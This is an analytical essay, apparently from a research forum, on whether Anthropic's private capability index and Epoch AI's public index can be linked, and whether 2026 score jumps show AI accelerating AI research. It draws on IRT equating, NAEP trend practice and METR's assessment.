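The alternative to refitting is fixed-parameter calibration, which leaves published scores unchanged. In *IRT Versus Conventional Equating Methods*, Petersen, Cook and Stocking (1983) compared these two approaches and curve matching on the SAT. Fitting all the data together was the most stable of the three. Simple linear methods were adequate when the forms were nearly alike, but IRT was more stable when they differed somewhat in content and length. Successive AI benchmarks differ far more than SAT forms do, which is a reason to prefer IRT, though it may be less stable than it was on the SAT.

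Habba and colleagues found little difference on AI benchmarks between keeping old difficulty values and refitting them. But keeping old values is riskier when the newest benchmark is also the hardest, because an index would have to fix that benchmark's difficulty when the estimate is most uncertain. Suppose an early fit puts the difficulty at 175, and results from later models show that it should have been 168. An index that keeps the old value will overrate any later model whose score depends mainly on that benchmark, by up to 7 points. A refit corrects the mistake, but last year's chart then no longer matches this year's.

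Neither fixing a benchmark's difficulty nor refitting it removes a bias that grows with time, because both methods assume a single difficulty for all models. If leaked questions make the benchmark effectively one point easier each year, a model tested this year gets an advantage over one tested last year.

Since the 1980s, NAEP has run one assessment that changes with school curricula and another that stays almost the same. Haertel notes that their trends do not quite match over the years they share. Questions in the second series also go out of date. One of the original mathematics objectives, for example, was calculation with a slide rule, and NAEP ended its long-term science trend after 1999 because the questions were outdated. When NAEP updated the remaining long-term tests in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP continued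 the trend.

An index of AI capability could copy this arrangement. For the main series, analysts would refit all the data and include older models' revised scores in each release. A second series would keep the benchmarks and their parameters fixed as a check. If only the refitted series bent upward, analysts would know to examine the new benchmarks first. The fixed series would need replacing much sooner than NAEP's did, because the best models would soon score near the maximum on most of its benchmarks.

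### Why the top of the scale moves most

Some parts of a scale drift more than others. *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions* (2008) found that the SAT's tables for converting right answers into scores were very stable from 1995 to 2003, but less so for extremely high and low results. AI indices are also less stable at the top, where a shortage of hard benchmarks makes the problem worse.

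Epoch AI's formulas show how quickly precision falls. If p is the expected score, dividing the noise in the score, 2σ√(p(1 − p)), by the gain from one extra point of capability, a × p × (1 − p), gives the error in capability from a single benchmark:

2σ ÷ (a√(p(1 − p))).

The table uses a noise level σ of 10 percentage points and a slope a of 0.10, and assumes that the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known exactly.

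| Expected score | Error in capability from one benchmark |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 5.0 points |
| 95% | 9.2 points |
| 99% | 20.1 points |

Twenty benchmarks on which a model scores about 95% measure its capability only about as well as four on which it scores 50%. If a lab adds one hard benchmark to the twenty easy ones, and the model scores 50% on it, that benchmark gets about a fifth of the total weight. An error of 10 points in the estimate of its difficulty would move the model's capability score by about 2 points, which is more than either AECI score moved between July and September.

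Errors of that size are plausible for a new benchmark. Suppose the best current model scores 5% on it. If the slope is 0.10, the benchmark's difficulty is 29 points above that model's capability, since ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.10 = 29.4. If the slope is 0.15, the gap is 20 points. It is hard to tell the two slopes apart from scores close to zero. When a later model scores 50%, this benchmark alone would put it either 29 or 20 points ahead of the earlier one, depending on the slope. Other benchmarks will reduce this uncertainty, but few are hard enough to help much. The estimates settle only after several models have scored in the middle of the benchmark's range, and by then newer models have been released.

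Anthropic's September intervals fit this explanation. Mythos 5 has results on 97 benchmarks and Mythos 5.1 on 46. If all the benchmarks were independent and equally informative, the interval for Mythos 5.1 would be about 45% wider than the one for Mythos 5, because √(97 ÷ 46) ≈ 1.45. It is only 18% wider (10.8 points versus 9.2). The additional benchmarks for Mythos 5 seem to have added little information, as one would expect if most were too easy or tested similar skills.

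More hard benchmarks would help, but only once the estimates of their difficulty are reliable. After the 1986 episode, Rothman reported, NAEP's researchers recommended that a new question count toward long-term trends only after two consecutive assessments had included it. An AI index might similarly exclude a benchmark from its trend until models from two successive generations had scored between 10% and 90% on it. That would keep the least certain difficulty estimates out of the trend, but it would also leave even fewer hard benchmarks for the newest model, which would widen the interval around its score until the next generation arrived.

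## Whether the jumps in Anthropic's index survive linking

Anthropic's private index jumped twice in 2026, in April with Claude Mythos Preview and again in the autumn. Some readers took the jumps as evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. For that to be true, the index must have started rising faster, the models' capability must have done the same, and AI assistance must have been the reason. Researchers can check the first condition against the public index, which gives weaker evidence about capability and almost none about causes.

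### Why the April ratio ran from 1.86 to 4.3

A slope ratio compares the rate of improvement after a chosen date with the rate before it, and Anthropic's ratio for Mythos Preview depended heavily on the date chosen. Two figures in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, explain most of the variation in that ratio. The best Claude models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above an extension of that trend.

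Suppose every earlier model lay exactly on the old line, which rises by b points a year, and the newest model is J points above it. If t is the time in years since the chosen date, the rate after that date is b + J/t, so

slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (b × t).

| Chosen date | Time before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio | Effect of a 2-point error in the last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29, 2025) | 6.2 months | 1.8 | ±0.3 |
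| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 4.4 months | 2.2 | ±0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 2.0 months | 3.6 | ±0.9 |

One high score at the end of a straight line is therefore enough to produce roughly the range that Anthropic reported. The ratio is largest, and least reliable, when the later period is shortest. A linking error of 2 points over the two months since Opus 4.6 changes the later rate by 12 points a year, which is nearly as much as the earlier rate itself. Errors of this size are realistic, since routine refits moved two Claude scores by 1.4 and 1.8 points over the summer.

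An error of 2 points would change the size of the bend but not remove it. The ratio would fall to 1 only if Mythos Preview's score were 5.8 points too high. That would be an error of about two standard deviations if the score was as uncertain as the later score of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic's intervals are only half as wide as they should be, it would be about one standard deviation, which wouldn't be unusual. Anthropic's check, which removed whole families of benchmarks, makes it less likely that one group of tests caused the jump, but it can't detect an error that most of the benchmarks share.

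### A step or a steeper line

A slope ratio above 1 can mean that progress has become permanently faster, or that one model was unusually good and progress then continued at the old rate. We can distinguish these using the scores of later models, which stay about the same distance above the old trend line after a one-time jump, but move another 13.6 points above it each year if the rate has doubled.

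Epoch AI's public data allow the same comparison on the ECI, although its September 1 table has no score for Mythos Preview. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nine Claude models each set a new record for Anthropic on the ECI. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.0 points a year.

The table shows how far each later model is above the old line on each index. Anthropic calculated the AECI figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The rest are rough calculations that neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI has endorsed. The AECI scores come from several refits, so that column could easily be off by a point or two.

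| Model | Release (2026) | Above the old AECI line | Above the old ECI line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | +5.8 | No score |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Mythos 5 (AECI), Fable 5 (ECI) | June 9 | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | +3.9 | +2.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | +3.7 | No score |

The two indices agree surprisingly well. On both indices, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are on the old line, and the model released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is more than 4 points above it. The internal benchmarks did not create this jump, because the ECI does not use them.

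The public evidence is limited. Judging by the scatter of the nine earlier models, a new model that followed the old trend would land within about 4 points of it 95% of the time. Fable 5 is just outside that range and Opus 5 is well inside it. Fable 5 is also only a substitute for Mythos Preview, though it may be a good one, since a commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concludes from an Anthropic chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training.

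Both columns fit a one-time upward shift better than a lasting change of pace. If Anthropic's rate had doubled in April, Mythos 5.1 would have been about 11 points above the old AECI line by September, but it was 3.7 points above. The September refit alone, which avoids mixing scales, puts Mythos 5.1 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after twelve weeks, a rate of 11 points a year. A 2-point error in that gap would change the rate by about 9 points a year, so the refit can't establish a slowdown, but it shows no sign of a doubling.

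The size of the step also depends on the subject. At the old rate, 5.8 AECI points is about five months of progress. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead. Anthropic considered the model so capable in this field that it withheld it from general release. Ho collects the public evidence on those abilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* An index with many cybersecurity benchmarks would show a larger step in April than one with few.

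### The frontier across all labs

The step is much harder to see when other companies' models are included. Epoch AI fits one line to the 13 reasoning models that had the best ECI score of any lab's models when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. (A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers.) The line rises 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within 2.2 points of it. The comparable line for non-reasoning models rises only 6 points a year.

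In June, Fable 5 was 4.6 points above Anthropic's own trend line but only half a point above the trend line for all labs, so it was a jump for Anthropic but roughly on schedule for the industry. By this measure, Anthropic had been about three and a half months behind the frontier, and the new class of model let it catch up.

The straight line doesn't rule out a modest acceleration. If we split the 13 record-holders at October 2025, scores rise by about 14 points a year in the earlier group and about 18 in the later one. But the later group begins with GPT-5 Pro, whose score is unusually low for its date, and this makes the later line steeper. If that line starts with GPT-5 in August, the rate is about 17. Thirteen models are too few to show whether such a difference is real.

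### The autumn scores

The second jump looks much larger. Mythos 5.1 had an AECI of 161.98 on September 1. According to another commenter in the same discussion, the November card for Mythos 5.2 lists an AECI of 177.12. On December 4, Lifland quoted a new Anthropic post on measuring capabilities and pacing the frontier, which lists 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased model.

The November score is 15 points higher than the September score, but the two are probably not on the same scale, and the difference is meaningful only if they are. If they were, the gain would be more than a year's progress at the rate before Mythos Preview, made in about ten weeks.

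We can check this with METR's November assessment. By dprkay's reading of its chart, AECI scores rise by 29 points a year after October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024, these two rates give the following scores.

| Date | Score on the trend | Published score near that date |
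|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | 150 | – |
| September 1, 2026 | 176 | 161.98 (Mythos 5.1, September card) |
| September 23, 2026 | 178 | 177.12 (Mythos 5.2, November card) |

METR observed an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, so the model already existed then. Its score fits the trend almost exactly, while the score of Mythos 5.1 is 14 points below it. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still fixed at 130 and lay close to the trend. METR may also have dated some models by their first internal use instead of their release. These uncertainties could account for a few points but hardly for 14.

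Remarks in the forum discussion suggest a similar shift. Lifland says the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model is about the same as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Another commenter calculates that an Opus model improving at that pace would reach 185 by mid-November. Both can be right only if Opus 5.5 is at about 179 on the new scale and Opus 5 at about 172. In September, Opus 5 scored 160.73.

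Anthropic most likely changed the scale substantially between the September 1 card and the November figures. Routine refits had moved scores by less than 2 points, whereas this change moved them by more than 10. Even among the recent scores, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ by 2.3 points, although they are the same model. The commenter who noticed this suspected a change in weighting. Until Anthropic publishes older models' scores beside the new ones, nobody should read the 15 points as a gain in capability.

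The gap of 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model is more likely to survive linking, because both scores come from the same post. It equals about three months of progress at METR's rate of 29 points a year.

### What the public index gives for the same models

The ECI also shows an autumn jump, though a smaller one. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in October, and the commenter who quoted the score of Mythos 5.2 gives 173 as Epoch AI's score for Fable 5.2. (The commenter's link opens Epoch AI's page with a software engineering subset selected, so it is worth checking that 173 is the overall score. Fable 5.1 had 167 on that subset, which would make the gain 6 points instead of 9.)

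A score of 173 would be about 9 points above the old line for Claude models. Epoch AI's line for all labs, extended to November 12, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore high for its date but within that interval. Epoch AI has changed its fitting method since it calculated that line, which may have shifted the newest scores by about a point.

The links calculated from September's scores don't fit November's. They convert an AECI of 177.12 to an ECI between 178 and 182, which is 5 to 9 points too high. In September, one AECI point corresponded to slightly more than one ECI point. On the line through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the November scores, it corresponds to about 0.9.

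The same commenter converted scores this way to estimate the unreleased model's ECI, adding the 7-point gap in AECI to Fable 5.2's public score to get about 180. A group of forecasters had estimated that AI could automate coding at an ECI of 183, so the commenter concluded that this level was one or two months away. The conversion treats a private point as equal to a public one. Fable 5.2's December score implies 0.87 public points per private point, which would make the estimate 179. The margin of error is a bigger problem, because an uncertainty of 5 points in either direction would be two and a half months at the pace the commenter assumes, which is longer than the forecast itself.

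### METR's estimate

METR's assessment is the most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

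METR's main estimate from the AECI is a ratio of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

METR's longer period makes its estimate much less sensitive to a single bad score than the April ratio was. A 2-point error at the end of a year changes the rate by 2 points a year, while the same error over two months changes it by 12. But a change in the scale can still distort the slope ratio unless it stretches every gap equally. The autumn change seems to have stretched the top of the scale more than the rest. The earlier rate rose only from 13.6 to about 15 points a year, while the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 5 apparently grew from 31 points to about 42.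 That would increase the slope ratio even if no model had changed.

The table compares METR's estimate with rough calculations from other published scores, all divided at about October 2025.

| Scores | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, November scale, including unreleased models (METR) | About 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
| AECI, cards up to September 1 | 13.6 | About 18 | 1.3 |
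| ECI, record-setting Claude models up to June 2026 | 13 | 19 | 1.4 |
| ECI, the same plus Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 | 13 | 21 to 22 | 1.6 |
| ECI, best model from any lab up to June 2026 | 14 | 18 | 1.3 |

Every ratio is above 1, so some of the bend remains on the public scale. The public scores don't show a doubling, though one is still possible. For the Claude models up to June, the later rate depends on only six models, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 27 points a year, which would put the ratio anywhere from 0.9 to 2.0.

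Either scale could be the more accurate one. In September, the top of the AECI may have been too compressed, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the newest models. Adding hard benchmarks would correct this by revealing gaps that the old scale hid. But if the new benchmarks favor the work that Anthropic's models do best, the new scale exaggerates the gaps. Scores for a few non-Claude models on both versions would help distinguish these possibilities.

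METR faced a similar problem when the ratio fell to 1.4 after it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent gains look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that its scores understate its models' abilities by comparison. The first is a fault in the scale, while the second would mean that the scale does not work the same way for every lab.

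Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He thinks that the unreleased models rule this out and that the newest of them raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic card to 1.9.

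dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found an intermediate reading that also fits well: a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one. This agrees with METR that there was more than a jump, but it gives the continuing acceleration a smaller share of the rise. The choice matters for forecasts, because a jump happens once while a steeper slope keeps adding points. With the data so noisy, and the scale itself in doubt, dprkay's reading seems at least as good as a single bend in October.

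### Whether capability itself sped up

An index can bend while ability improves at a steady rate. Benchmark designers base new tests on what current models can do, and AI companies train their models with those tests in mind. dprkay suggests that this feedback could push scores toward straight lines whatever the true trend. If so, a bend could mean only that designers or companies had changed their habits. Two indices that use the same benchmarks could then bend together, so the agreement between the ECI and the AECI is weaker evidence of a bend in capability than of a bend in scores.

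Measures that work differently are more useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months on average. The current doubling time is only slightly shorter than this average, so progress has been fast throughout the period. However, the longer horizons come from new, harder tasks, so even this comparison depends on the old and new tasks measuring the same thing.

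METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks." It based this mainly on the model's performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's comparison of the two models supports a real improvement in the autumn, but it can't show how large the improvement is in points.

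The acceleration of 2024 shows how uneven such a change can be. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index built from the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions, but it could also have missed a small change in slope because it had only about a year of earlier data.

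Something similar may be true of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work. Companies can train models very efficiently on tasks with clear answers because a computer can check the results. Progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up somewhat at Anthropic, but there is much less evidence of a general acceleration.

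### Whether AI was the cause

Even a perfect link between the indices could not show why progress sped up, because more computing power, more researchers or a better training method would raise the scores in the same way as AI assistance.

Anthropic attributed the April jump, the gains of Mythos Preview, to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model did not meet its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The dates partly support the company, because staff could not use an early version widely until February 24, six weeks before the card appeared. Mythos Preview could therefore have contributed little to its own development, and most of any AI assistance must have come from weaker models.

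Assistance from Mythos Preview would show up only in later models, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay while researchers learn to use a new tool and the next training run finishes. If the slope changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the later rate is 1.69 times the old one. This fits about as well as assuming no delay, so the scores can't be used to tell when AI assistance began to matter.

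METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Applying the same share to METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling lies inside that range, which is why METR and Anthropic could describe much the same evidence so differently.

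Anthropic's private estimate was closer to the threshold of 2 than its public wording implied. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public August report described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference of 0.03 between that figure and the threshold is far smaller than any of the errors in this kind of measurement, so a policy that depends on which side of 2 the estimate falls requires more precision than the data can provide.

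The most interesting rival explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and now includes a reply to METR's assessment. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and it came from using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, on a large scale for reasoning. Anthropic's progress sped up only once, in late 2025, by a similar factor. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method a year later. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the earlier acceleration, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

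Epoch AI's scores support part of this argument. Claude models' scores show no clear bend in 2024, and the best of them rise faster after October 2025. But before then, Claude models were already gaining about 13 ECI points per year, roughly twice the rate of the non-reasoning frontier and close to the reasoning frontier's 14 points. Catching up could therefore have sped Anthropic up much less than the argument suggests. Its later acceleration on the public index also looks smaller than OpenAI's. The theory could explain some of the late 2025 bend, though METR thought the bend had other causes too. It doesn't explain a second rise in autumn 2026 as easily.

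Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models are not far behind. In OpenAI's published data, researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing. This difference is a good reason not to treat lines of code as research progress. It is weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, because a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments while AI made each one more useful.

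Anthropic's researchers did not all agree either. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven whom METR quotes pointed to hiring, one as the largest factor and the other as one of the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the description "non-AI factor." According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.
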